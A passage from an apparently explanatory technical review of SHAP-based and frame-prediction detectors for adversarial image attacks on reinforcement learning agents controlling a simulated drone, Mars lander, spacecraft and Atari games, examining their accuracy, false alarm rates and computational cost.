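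A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same small filters everywhere. Hickling and colleagues' detector has six convolutional layers, with a pooling layer after every second one to shrink the image, followed by five fully connected layers. Its input is the SHAP maps of the five depth images. Hickling and colleagues left out the SHAP values of the goal's bearing and distance because the attack changes only the images. This may lose some information, since changing one input of a non-linear network can also change the SHAP values of the others.

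They trained the detector on 5,000 observations from the agent's own training, with attacks of 20 rounds at an ε of 1. Its accuracy was 99% on the training data and 90% on validation data. They then flew the drone through the validation course and gave the detector both the normal observation and a manipulated version at every time step. Accuracy fell to 80%. The drop at each stage suggests that the detector partly overfitted to its training examples, and that observations from a complete flight differ from those in its training data.

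Hickling and colleagues offer a different explanation for the 80%. Only about 61% of attacks change the agent's decision much, and the others may leave the SHAP values almost unchanged. This fits the result closely, since a detector that caught every effective attack, missed all the others and never raised a false alarm would score (100 + 61)/2 = 80.5% on an evenly split test. But they do not report how the errors divide between false alarms and missed attacks, so the match may be a coincidence. Their detector for the 48-unit layer did better, so 80% is not the limit for this drone.

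Some of the errors may be unavoidable. If the attack leaves the image unchanged when the drone is very close to an obstacle, the normal and manipulated versions are identical but have different labels, so any detector will misclassify one of them.

A more serious gap is that Hickling and colleagues did not train the same convolutional network directly on the depth images. The attack adds a pattern of small changes to every image, and the network might detect that pattern without SHAP values. Both detectors they compared took SHAP maps as input, so the rise from 56% to 80% is evidence that convolutional layers help but does not show that the maps do. They also tested only one attack method at one setting, and did not test an attacker who knows about the detector.

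### The cost of 163,840 inputs

Computing exact SHAP values requires the output for every coalition. The times in the table assume 30 stored observations and sequential runs of the drone's policy, each taking 0.05 seconds.

| Inputs | Coalitions | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 6.4 minutes |
| 16 | 65,536 | 27 hours |
| 163,840 | about 10^49,321 | about 10^49,321 seconds |

Faster hardware makes no difference to the last row.

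KernelSHAP samples the coalitions, but the number of runs it needs still grows with the number of inputs. Its regression has one coefficient per input, and without further assumptions it needs at least as many coalitions as coefficients. For the drone that means 163,840 coalitions with 30 stored observations each, or 4.9 million runs, which would take almost three days at 0.05 seconds a run. Useful accuracy would take far longer. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain one image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels. At the same 64 samples per pixel, explaining a single decision by the drone would take about six months. Doing many runs at once would shorten this, but the drone needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

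The regression is itself a large calculation, on top of the model runs. According to Lundberg and Lee, the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Solving it directly involves a table with a row and a column for every pixel, which would take up about 215 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry.

Images also have many pixels that contribute almost nothing, and these slow the sampling down. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compared several sampling methods on tabular data. A version of KernelSHAP that samples each coalition together with its complement was the most accurate for a given number of samples on the datasets with 10 and 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that take more samples for the inputs whose contributions vary most were more accurate. Adding 100 inputs with no effect to the smallest dataset made accuracy improve more slowly for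 all the methods, but the slowdown was smallest for these adaptive ones.

DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions. One backward pass gives the contributions of all 163,840 pixels to one output, relative to one stored observation. The total computation is therefore roughly that of one pass through the network, multiplied by the number of stored observations and the number of outputs. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, because a convolutional network does more work on larger images. Even on the small digit images, Chen and colleagues found DeepSHAP about ten times faster than KernelSHAP and the other sampling methods.

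It was still far too slow for the drone. Hickling and colleagues computed values for both outputs, more than 300,000 in all, at every time step. Their table gives a run time of 13.33 seconds, plus 0.16 seconds for the detector, while their text gives between 20.8 and 21.1 seconds, and they do not explain the difference. Choosing an action takes about 0.05 seconds, so the drone could choose roughly 250 to 400 actions while it waits for one explanation. They conclude that at 21 seconds the detector could check only one observation during a flight through the course. They could test the detector at every time step because a simulator can pause while it runs, but a real drone can't.

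Preparing the detector was slow too. Explaining 5,000 training observations at 13.33 seconds each takes about 18 hours, or twice that if each one also has a manipulated copy.

The detector uses only the yaw values, so leaving out the forward speed would cut the computation time by up to half. Reducing the background from 30 observations to one would cut it by up to another factor of 30. Together, these changes would reduce the time from 13.33 seconds to about 0.2 seconds at best, which is still four times as long as choosing an action takes. Using a single reference observation would also bring back the blind spots that Chen and colleagues found.

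### Grouping pixels into patches

Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to treat a patch of neighbouring pixels as one player that is either present or absent as a whole. LIME does this with image regions called superpixels, and replaces an absent region with an average of the pixels around it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* recommends grouping for images because it greatly reduces the computation most methods need. Grouping also makes sense because a single pixel means little by itself.

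Grouping pixels into patches of 16 by 16 reduces the number of players in the drone's five images from 163,840 to 640. This cuts KernelSHAP's minimum running time from almost three days to 16 minutes, but exact values are still infeasible to compute because 640 players form about 10^193 coalitions. The exact calculation takes 27 hours with 16 players, which would require patches of 10,240 pixels, nearly a third of an image.

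Grouping pixels into patches does not speed up DeepSHAP, because it still computes a value for every pixel. Summing those values gives one number per patch, but not always the number the patch would get as a single player. Suppose an output is 1 if two pixels and the goal bearing are all known, and 0 otherwise. As separate players, the three inputs get 1/3 each, so the two pixels together get 2/3. If the pixels form one patch, the patch and the bearing are the only players, and each gets 1/2. Both sets of values satisfy efficiency, but they measure different things, and a detector trained on one shouldn't receive the other.

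Grouping pixels into patches loses detail. If a patch covers the whole width of a distant column, one side's push to the right can cancel the other side's push to the left, making the patch look unimportant even though the drone is reacting to the column. Grouping would also hide the fine disturbance that Hickling and colleagues expected their convolutional detector to find.

Grouping inputs into patches preserves their total. In the linear example, a patch containing all hundred weak inputs would have a value of −0.25 under the attack and 0 under the noise, so grouping could make the two easier to tell apart. Hickling and colleagues instead computed SHAP values for the 48 outputs of the recurrent layer. They did not try patches or a second network trained to predict the SHAP values in one pass.

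## The same drone: taking SHAP values from a hidden layer

The pixel detector takes more than 13 seconds to compute SHAP values for a decision that the drone makes in about 0.05 seconds. Hickling and colleagues' other detector avoids nearly all of that computation by explaining the yaw rate using 48 numbers inside the policy network instead of 163,840 pixels.

### Cutting the network in two

The 48 numbers are the outputs of the recurrent layer, which combines what the convolutional layers have extracted from the five depth images. Hickling and colleagues cut the network just after this layer, into an image half and a decision half. The image half takes the depth images and returns the 48 numbers. The decision half takes these numbers, along with the goal's bearing and distance, and returns the forward speed and yaw rate. Run in sequence, the two halves compute the same function as the original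 policy.

DeepSHAP then explains only the decision half, with the 48 hidden outputs, the bearing and the distance as players. The detector uses only the hidden outputs' SHAP values for the yaw rate.

Hickling and colleagues chose this layer because it is the smallest one that depends on the depth images alone. The attack alters just those images, which affect the drone's actions only through the layer's 48 numbers, so an attack that leaves all 48 unchanged cannot affect the drone's course.

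The stored observations used as background data must also be converted to the new form, so the image half has to process each stored set of depth images once, before the flight.

DeepSHAP computes the 48 values partway through calculating the pixel values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hidden output is 0.8 now and 0.3 for a stored observation, and that DeepSHAP gives it a multiplier of 0.4 to the yaw output. Its contribution is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. When DeepSHAP explains pixels, it computes the same 0.2 as it works backward, then continues through the image layers to divide it among the pixels that moved the hidden output from 0.3 to 0.8. With the same background data, the 48 values have the same total as all the pixel values, provided the software preserves totals through the recurrent layer. Stopping at the cut also avoids having to pass contributions through that layer.

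### Where the speed-up comes from

The table gives the published run times in seconds for one time step.

| | Pixels | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| Computing SHAP values | 13.33 | 0.019 |
| Running the detector | 0.162 | 0.001 |
| Total | 13.54 | 0.076 |

Computing the SHAP values is about 700 times faster, mainly because DeepSHAP no longer has to work back through nine convolutional layers and the recurrent layer for every stored observation. There are also about 3,400 times fewer values to compute, but as with grouping pixels into patches, this alone would save almost no time, because DeepSHAP's running time depends mainly on the layers it has to pass through.

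The times support this. The whole explanation takes 0.019 seconds, about a third as long as one forward run of the full policy, which would hardly have been possible if the calculation included the image layers. The detector is faster because it reads 480 values instead of 163,840.

At 0.076 seconds per step, the drone could choose an action and check it about 13 times a second. These times presumably come from the computer that ran the simulation, and a drone's on-board computer might be slower.

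### What the 48 values leave out

A pixel map shows that the left side of a column pushes the drone to the left, but a SHAP value for the 23rd hidden output doesn't correspond to any place in the image. That output may respond to a nearby column in one scene and to the horizon in another. Tracing it back to the pixels would require the calculation that the cut was meant to avoid.

The total of the 48 values is easier to interpret, because it measures the combined effect of the depth images. Hickling and colleagues plotted it over one flight, together with the SHAP values of the goal's bearing and distance. The distance had little effect on the yaw rate. The bearing always pushed the drone back towards the goal. Between steps 8 and 16, an obstacle forced the drone off its line. The bearing's push grew stronger, but the depth images' push stayed high enough to keep the drone from turning back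 into the obstacle. These three curves are probably more useful than the pixel maps for explaining a flight to a person, although they don't show which obstacle the drone is avoiding.

Qian and colleagues face the same loss of meaning in ReShap, which uses extracted features to replace an agent's network with a simpler policy. Their network compresses the game images into 16 numbers. They ran the trained Atari agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded these numbers and the chosen action at every step, and fitted a decision tree, a linear formula and a logistic regression to reproduce the actions. SHAP values show which of the 16 numbers matter to the agent, but they are not used to fit the simpler policies.

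In one *Ms. Pac-Man* example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but they don't show whether the agent is fleeing a ghost or heading for a pellet. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the decision into words, it only restated which features were above or below their thresholds. They list the features' lack of clear meaning as a limitation and plan to use models that handle both images and text to interpret them.

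Their user study doesn't settle whether people can work with such features, because participants seem to have used a different tree from the published one. The study's four questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12, some above 20,000, whereas the published tree starts by testing feature 13 against 0.81.

The stand-ins are easier to read on the lunar lander, where the features are physical quantities, but the decision trees kept only 46% to 82% of the agents' return there. Choosing the same action as the agent more often also did not guarantee a better return. For one agent, the decision tree matched its action in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression matched in 73% and earned 198.4%.

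### The detector that reads ten steps

The 48 values from a single step contain limited information, so Hickling and colleagues gave their detector the values from ten consecutive steps. The detector starts with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer of 100 units, which reads the sequence one step at a time and carries forward a memory that it learns to add to or erase. Four fully connected layers then turn the LSTM's output into a score between 0 and 1.

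Hickling and colleagues flew the simulated drone through the training course and generated a normal and a manipulated example at every step, until they had 15,000 of each. They did this because combining stored observations at random would have produced sequences that never occur in flight. They stopped training the detector after 1,200 passes through the data, when validation accuracy was highest, although with more training it labelled all its training samples correctly. When they stopped, its accuracy was 95% in training, 91% in validation and 90% in testing. Their abstract gives 91%, but 90% is the fairer figure, since they used the validation accuracy to decide when to stop.

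The pixel detector had reached 80%. Hickling and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is better at picking up differences that the convolutional network missed. That may be true, but the detectors' training data also differed. The LSTM had more samples, they came from continuous flights, and each covered ten steps. An LSTM trained on pixel values, or a simpler network trained on the 48 values from a single step, would help show which change mattered.

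### What 90% accuracy means for a flight

The drone is meant to stop at any alarm, and Hickling and colleagues leave finding the correct action after one to future work. A false alarm would therefore stop the drone needlessly. They separated false alarms from missed attacks in their tests but published only the overall accuracy. If the test was evenly split between normal and attacked inputs, 90% accuracy could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 20%.

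The table shows what different rates would mean for a 40-step flight without an attack, if the detector checked every step and its errors were independent.

| False alarm rate per step | Flights with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

If the detector's false alarm and miss rates were both 10%, the drone would complete only about one normal flight in 67 without an unnecessary stop. To let 95% of normal flights finish, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13% per step.

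Assuming independence overstates how many normal flights false alarms would stop. Two consecutive samples share nine of their ten steps, so an odd moment that triggers one alarm will often trigger several. If false alarms came in blocks of ten steps, each flight would have four chances of a false alarm instead of 40, and 66% of normal flights would finish. The other third would still stop unnecessarily.

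Overlap also weakens the remedy of stopping only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent at 10%, about 97% of normal flights would finish under this rule, but overlapping samples make runs of false alarms much more likely. Waiting also takes time, and the attacks that cut the drone's completion rate to 35% lasted only five steps.

Hickling and colleagues could reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold above 0.5. The increase in missed attacks might be acceptable, because the detector has several chances to catch an attack that lasts several steps. They report results at only one threshold, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

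### Manipulation or sharp turns

The detector may be responding to sudden changes of course rather than to manipulation. The 48 values and the values for the bearing and distance add up to the difference between the yaw output and its average. The bearing and distance usually change gradually, so when the yaw output jumps, most of the jump appears in the 48 values. An attack that suddenly turns the drone produces such a jump, but so does a normal manoeuvre, as happened with the swimmer's motor.

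Normal flights also contain many large jumps in yaw rate. In the flight that Hickling and colleagues plotted, the yaw rate varied widely up to step 24 as the drone lined up with a gap between obstacles. It swung again near the goal, where a small movement changes the bearing a great deal. A detector that relied on the size of the jump would raise false alarms at these points, and an unnecessary stop could leave the drone between two obstacles. The detector can avoid these false alarms only if manipulation also changes how the total is divided among the 48 SHAP values.

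The accuracy figure is some evidence that it does. On an evenly split test, 90% accuracy requires detecting at least 80% of manipulated samples, even with no false alarms. In the earlier tests, at most 61% of attacks changed the drone's decision by a third or more. If each manipulated sample contained nine normal steps and one attacked step, the detector must have caught at least about half of the attacks with smaller effects. But if the attack altered all ten steps, nearly every sample would include at least one large change, and this argument fails.

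Hickling and colleagues don't specify whether their samples had one attacked step or ten. The choice also affects how the detector would work in flight. If it was trained on samples with one attacked step, an attack lasting more than ten steps would eventually leave no normal step in the sequence for comparison. If it was trained on samples with ten, the start of an attack would be unlike anything in its training data.

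Giving the same LSTM only the last ten yaw outputs, one number per step, would help to answer the question. If it also reached about 90%, the SHAP values would add little. Another test could give it the 48 hidden outputs directly, since the SHAP values are computed from them. Hickling and colleagues ran neither test and did not report the detector's results on sharp but normal turns separately.

As with the pixel detector, they describe only one attack setting, so the 90% measures how well the LSTM recognises the attack it was trained on. A weaker attack might produce smaller shifts in the SHAP values, and an attacker who knew about the detector could look for image changes that turn the drone gradually over several steps.

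### A follow-up with a spacecraft's camera

There appears to be no published test of the SHAP detector on a real drone, although Hickling and colleagues named real-world testing as a next step. Their university has since worked with real drones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) covers drones that cooperate in search and rescue, and it cites the detector paper. The closest follow-up protects a spacecraft's camera system.

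*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for attacks on a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from images taken by an approaching spacecraft. The network is not a reinforcement learning agent, and a simple guidance rule steers the spacecraft using its estimates. Like the drone's detector, this one uses DeepSHAP values from a hidden layer, which here has 1,000 outputs.

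The LSTM, however, reads a sequence that comes from a single image. The network returns nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation, and each has its own list of 1,000 SHAP values. The LSTM reads these nine lists one after another. Research Plus' *Protecting AI guided spacecraft from cyber threats*, a summary of the project, describes the LSTM as a way to spot inconsistencies over time, but the design in the paper doesn't compare one image with the next.

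The detector reads one image at a time, so it can't respond to a jump between images and must rely on the pattern of SHAP values within each one. That makes the result useful evidence on the question of sharp turns. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 15,000 normal samples and 15,000 manipulated with the fast gradient sign method at five strengths. They then tested it on three simulated approaches and on laboratory photographs of a one-ninth scale model of the satellite, taken by a camera on a robot arm. Before the laboratory test, they retrained the detector on computer-generated images of that model. The table gives its accuracy, with the attack strength ε as a fraction of the pixel range.

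| ε | Simulated approaches | Laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The published averages are 99.21% and 96.29%, slightly below the plain averages of these results, 99.5% and 97.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The averages are not very informative because they include the strongest attacks, which are easy to catch. An ε of 0.5 moves pixels by half their full range, which anyone would notice in the image. The weakest setting, about 2.5/255, is the most relevant to a hidden attack.

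Wang and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate either, but their results allow an estimate. The detector made no errors on the photographs at the three highest attack strengths, so it raised no false alarms in those runs. Because normal photographs are the same at every attack strength, nearly all the errors at an ε of 0.01 should be missed attacks. Attacks began at random with a probability of 20% and lasted ten frames, so roughly 70% of the frames were manipulated. With errors on 9.56% of all frames, the detector would have missed about 13% of the manipulated ones.

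The detector's false alarm rate on real photographs was near zero, which is encouraging because it had trained only on computer-generated images. But Wang and colleagues had replaced the background of each photograph with black, which removed much of what might have differed from the training images. The camera also moved steadily along one line, without swerving as a drone does between two columns.

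The missed attacks may matter less than you would expect from their number. In simulation, attacks at an ε of 0.01 never made the spacecraft miss its target position, even when they lasted 20 frames, but many attacks at 0.05 did when they lasted 15 or 20 frames. On the laboratory photographs, though, weak attacks shifted the estimated position more than in simulation, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether those shifts would make a spacecraft miss its target. They also trained and tested the detector on the same attack method at the same five strengths, so its accuracy on other attacks is unknown.

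## A simulated Mars lander: detection at different attack strengths

Hickling and colleagues describe only one attack setting for their drone detectors, so their results don't show how detection changes with attack strength. Aouf, who also worked on the drone study, later varied the strength in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024). Wang and Aouf trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft on Mars and attacked its camera images at five strengths. At each strength, they recorded how often the lander touched down safely and how often the detector labelled the images correctly.

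### Landing with a camera alone

The simulator renders a terrain model of Jezero Crater, about 14 by 7 kilometres, and calculates wind and drag from a database of the Martian climate. It ignores the lander's orientation, so the agent only outputs three thrusts, one along each axis. A landing succeeds if the lander touches down within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second.

At each step, the agent receives the current and previous camera images, both in colour and 24 × 24 pixels, for a total of 3,456 numbers. It has no altimeter or speed sensor, so it has to work out its height, position and speed from these two images. From 1,200 metres up, the image covers a square about 1,230 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 51 metres of ground. At 30 metres, a pixel covers about 1.3 metres. From high up, a movement of a few metres only slightly shifts the colours in the image,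 which may be one reason why small alterations do so much harm.

Because the terrain texture blurs as the camera approaches the ground, Wang and Aouf split the descent among three agents, one for heights above 400 metres, one for 400 down to 30 metres, and one for the last 30 metres. They trained the agents in that order, starting each later one from the states in which the previous one had left the lander. The reward penalised fuel use and any departure from a target velocity that shrinks near the ground. It added 40 points for a soft landing and subtracted 100 if the lander drifted so far that at least a fifth of the image showed no terrain. Without attacks, the three agents landed successfully in all 300 test flights.

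### A table of 48 SHAP values

In each agent, a convolutional feature extractor reduces the two images to 16 numbers, and a smaller network turns these into the three thrusts. As with the drone's hidden layer, Wang and Aouf used DeepSHAP to explain only the smaller network. This gives a table for each time step, with a row for each thrust and a column for each feature. The agent has no other inputs, so each row adds up to the thrust minus its average over the background data of 1,000 randomly chosen states.

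Wang and Aouf justify this choice by the computation needed to attribute every pixel. That argument is weaker here than for the drone, whose images have 47 times as many pixels, and they don't report running times for either approach. With only 16 players, they could also have checked DeepSHAP against exact Shapley values. That would take about 66 million runs of the small network per observation, which is too slow during a flight but feasible for a few recorded examples.

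The detector is an LSTM with 64 units, followed by fully connected layers. The drone's LSTM reads SHAP values for one output over ten consecutive time steps. The lander's LSTM reads SHAP values for all three outputs at a single time step, one output after another. Wang and Aouf reason that an attack on the images is likely to disturb all three thrusts together, and that an LSTM can learn how they depend on each other. But the order of the three axes has no meaning, and an ordinary network that reads all 48 SHAP values at once might do as well. They did not compare the two.

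Like the detector for the spacecraft's camera, the lander's detector processes each moment separately, so it can't respond to sudden jumps. It also has to handle the handovers between agents. Each agent has its own feature extractor, so the fifth feature above 400 metres may be unrelated to the fifth feature below it. Wang and Aouf describe one detector and one background set, and don't say whether they kept the three agents' data separate.

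Wang and Aouf trained and tested the detector on 30,000 normal tables and 30,000 from attacked images, with 6,000 at each of five strengths from 1/255 to 20/255. All the attacks used the single-step fast gradient sign method. Wang and Aouf don't explain what they used as the label in place of a correct thrust, which makes the attack hard to reproduce. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, and the detector's accuracy was 97.16% on the test data and 96.89% on the training data.

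### Results in flight

They then ran the agents, the attack and the detector together for 30 flights at each strength.

| Attack strength ε | Successful landings | Landing rate | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 99.64% |
| 15/255 | 1 of 30 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
| 10/255 | 6 of 30 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 5/255 | 12 of 30 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 1/255 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 84.0% |

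The detector is best at recognising the attacks that prevent landings. However, each row covers only 30 flights, so the landing rates are rough estimates. A true rate anywhere from about 25% to 58% could easily produce 12 landings out of 30, and 30 out of 30 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The published average landing rate is 48.67%, but the five rows average 32.67%. Both rates correspond to whole numbers of landings over 150 flights (73 and 49), so the higher one may come from a different set of runs, but Wang and Aouf don't mention one. The average detection accuracy of 96.35% matches its rows.

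Detection accuracy counts attacked and normal frames together, so the 84.0% is not the share of attacked frames the detector caught. Calculating that share requires knowing how many frames were attacked, and two sources describe this differently. Wang and Aouf write that each attack began at a random step and lasted 30 steps, or until touchdown if that came sooner. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the work, and its summary of the whole project, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), describes a nearly identical test in which the attack continued until touchdown. The LSTM's average accuracy in that test was 96.06%.

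The second description fits the numbers better. In the stored test data, about 1,200 of the 12,000 samples were attacks at 1/255. The detector made about 340 errors in total, so it missed at most 28% of those attacks. If the attacks in flight ran from a random step to touchdown, about half of all frames were attacked. Errors on 16% of frames would then mean that the detector missed about 32% of the attacked ones, which is close to that limit. If the attacks lasted only 30 steps in a flight of 160 steps or more, a length inferred from another of ESA's tests, the detector would have had to miss at least 85%.

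At 15/255, the detector was wrong on only 0.24% of frames. If half the frames were normal, as assumed above, its false alarm rate was at most about 0.5% per step. The drone study's results can't establish a rate nearly that low. But by the calculation used for the drone, a detector with a 0.5% rate would still raise a false alarm in about half of all 160-step flights.

### When a missed attack does no harm

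The weak detection result at 1/255 may matter little, because the detector exists to protect the landing and every landing succeeded at that strength. An alarm could even have done harm if it had caused the lander to abandon a descent that was going well.

We can also expect harmless attacks to be hard to detect, because the agent and the detector both depend on the image only through the 16 features. An attack that leaves the features unchanged leaves both the thrusts and the SHAP values unchanged. An attack that changes a thrust has to change the total of that thrust's row in the SHAP table by the same amount, and a larger change in thrust generally means larger changes in the table.

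A detector also doesn't need to catch every attacked frame. If it misses a third of them in an attack lasting dozens of steps, it will probably still raise an alarm within the first few. The number of steps before the first alarm would be a more useful measure than accuracy per frame, but Wang and Aouf don't report it.

Wang and Aouf didn't test 2/255, 3/255 or 4/255, so the results leave open what happens between 1/255 and 5/255. At 1/255 the detector misses perhaps a third of attacked frames, and no landing fails. At 5/255 it is almost always right, but 60% of landings fail. Attacks start to cause failures somewhere between the two, and an attacker who knew about the detector would look for a strength that causes failures while the detector still misses many frames. Detection may improve quickly enough that no such strength exists. Wang and Aouf also used the same five strengths for training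 and testing, so their results don't show how the detector performs at strengths it wasn't trained on.

Wang and Aouf also used the same attack method throughout, so the finding that 1/255 is harmless applies to a single gradient step. On photographs, the iterative method did more damage than the single step at small strengths, and the attack on the drone caused sharp turns by repeating steps of 1/255 without clipping the total change. An iterative attack limited to 2/255 or 3/255 might cause failures that a single step of the same size would not. They also omit a comparison with random noise, which would show how much the failures at 5/255 and above are due to the direction the attacker chose, and how much to the loss of image quality that any change of that size causes.

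### After the attack stops

ESA reports a harder test in which the attack begins at a random point between steps 0 and 130 and lasts 30 steps. The lander then continues with normal images, but from positions and speeds it never reached in training. The project also added a second detector, a transformer, which compares all the items in a sequence with each other instead of reading them one at a time.

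| Detector | Stored test data | Attack until touchdown | 30-step attack, then normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.16% | 96.06% | 90.16% |
| Transformer | 96.58% | 97.89% | 92.92% |

ESA concludes that the transformer is the better detector, although the LSTM did slightly better on the stored data. The drop in the last column matters more than the difference between the two detectors. If flights last 160 steps, at most 19% of the frames in this test were attacked, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right at least 81% of the time.

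Most of the extra errors are probably false alarms. If the LSTM missed attacked frames about as often as in the test with attacks until touchdown (at most 8% of them), those misses would be errors on only about 1.5% of all frames, and the remaining 8.4% would be false alarms. The detector would then raise a false alarm on about one normal frame in ten, at least 20 times the limit estimated for normal frames before an attack. This estimate depends on the assumed flight length and on the same mix of attack strengths, but it agrees with ESA's explanation that the detectors had to tell attacks apart from unfamiliar states.

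A detector for classifiers showed the same weakness when it rated unfamiliar but untouched pictures as suspicious. This weakness would matter in a real descent because a gust of wind or a weak engine, like an attack, could put the lander in an unfamiliar state. The detector might then report an attack just when the agent most needed its camera.

### From simulated to laboratory images

Nobody has tested the lander's detector on real images, which ESA attributes to the difficulty of simulating the Martian landing site. The best evidence of how much performance drops on real images comes from the group's other space system, a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation for an approaching spacecraft. That network was trained on images labelled with the correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning, so an attacker has a correct label to push the estimate away from.

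Wang and colleagues had more to gain from explaining a hidden layer here, because each colour image contains 1,071,360 numbers, while the layer has 1,000 outputs.

At the scale of the real satellite, the estimator's average position error was about 0.49 metres on the original simulated images and about 1.43 metres on photographs of a scale model. Under the weakest attack (ε = 0.01), the detector's accuracy was 97.67% on the simulated approaches and 90.44% on the photographs.

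These two accuracies aren't directly comparable because attacks covered roughly 56% of frames in simulation, where each lasted five frames, and 71% in the laboratory, where each lasted ten. If nearly all the errors were missed attacks, the detector missed about 4% of attacked frames in simulation and, as estimated earlier, 13% in the laboratory. The miss rate was therefore roughly three times as high on real images, even after Wang and colleagues had retrained the estimator and detector on rendered images of the model.

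In that test, the attacker altered the image digitally after the camera had taken it. ESA's summary also describes a physical attack, in which a projector cast the calculated pattern onto the model satellite and the camera photographed it. The detector's average rate of correct detection fell to 80%, from 96.29% for the digital attacks. ESA suggests that lighting and the camera's image processing were partly responsible for the drop. They could distort the projected pattern until it no longer resembled the attacks in the training data. This distortion might also weaken the attack, but the summary doesn't report how far the projected patterns shifted the estimated position, so it's unclear whether the detector missed harmful attacks or mostly harmless ones.

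The pose estimator results also show that harm does not always increase with attack strength. Wang and colleagues simulated 24 approaches at each strength, combining six starting distances for the attack with four durations from 5 to 20 frames. The spacecraft missed its target position in none of the approaches at an ε of 0.01, 10 at 0.05, 2 at 0.1, and 13 at each of 0.3 and 0.5. The dip at 0.1 may be due to chance or to the single-step attack, which follows a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. Whatever its cause, the dip is a reason not to estimate the lander's results at 3/255 from those at 1/255 and 5/255.

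### Strengthening the agent instead

Wang and Aouf leave the response to an alarm to future work, as the drone study did, but suggest correcting the agent's actions once the detector has found an attack. Quadir reports in *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, a news article from Wang and Aouf's university, that the group is now trying to make its networks less sensitive to attacks.

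Wang and Aouf also propose training landers against an adversary that disturbs the physics of the descent. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated Moon landing. They first trained a lander under random disturbances. They then trained a second agent to make the lander miss the landing pad by applying an outside force, misaligning the engine and reducing its efficiency. Although the second agent had to stay within the same limits as the random disturbances, it made the lander much less precise. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues conclude that tests with random disturbances can overestimate how robust a policy is.

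They then trained the two agents in turn. The lander became more robust to strong disturbances but lost some precision under mild ones, so they recommend mixing calm, random and adversarial conditions during training. The experiment is only indirectly relevant to the Mars detector because it involves no camera images and no detector. The lander also receives the current disturbances as part of its observation, whereas a real spacecraft would have to estimate them. Still, an opponent that searches for weaknesses found failures that a fixed set of tests had missed, and Wang and Aouf tested their detector only against a fixed set.

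## Atari agents: detecting manipulated inputs without SHAP values

The detectors for the drone and the lander reached accuracies of 90% and about 96% using SHAP values, but nobody has shown that they needed SHAP values. Several groups have detected manipulated inputs to agents without using attributions. Many of them worked with Atari games, where an attacker can alter every frame and the fall in the score measures the harm. The agents typically receive the last four frames at each step, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total.

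### Predicting the next frame

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) used the fact that each frame of a game is largely determined by the frames and actions before it. Their method has four steps.

1. A prediction network takes the previous frames and the agent's actions, and generates the frame that should come next.
2. The policy runs on the frame that actually arrived and again on the predicted frame, and returns a list of action probabilities for each.
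3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the received one.

Suppose an agent playing *Pong* gives up, stay and down probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the received frame. The absolute differences add up to 1.4, out of a possible 2. On an unaltered frame, a slightly wrong prediction might give a total of 0.1. An attack that barely changes the probabilities goes undetected, but it also does little harm at that step.

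The prediction network trains on a million frames of each game, recorded while the agent plays with 30% of its actions chosen at random. It needs no manipulated images, whereas the drone's LSTM trained on 15,000 manipulated samples. The fourth step also gives the agent a way to choose actions after an alarm, which the drone and the lander lack. Lin and colleagues found that agents using this step kept good scores even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Choosing random actions after an alarm did not work nearly as well.

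The detector was tested on *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Freeway*, *Chopper Command* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini and Wagner attack, with an ε of 0.003, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value. The detector generally did better than three detectors designed for image classifiers. The results are curves of recall (the detection rate) against precision (the share of alarms that are real).

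Lin and colleagues attacked about half of all steps, so the precision in these curves is higher than it would be in use, when attacks are rare. They also counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, arguing that including failed attempts could make a detector look unreasonably good. Including them would probably make their own detector look worse, since a failed attack leaves little difference between the two lists of probabilities.

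Detection depends on how well the network predicts frames. In *Pong*, Lin and colleagues saved the prediction network at several stages of its training and found that the versions that predicted better detected manipulated inputs more reliably. They expect the method to work in games and in controlled settings, such as a robot operating indoors, but consider outdoor scenes much harder because their appearance varies so much.

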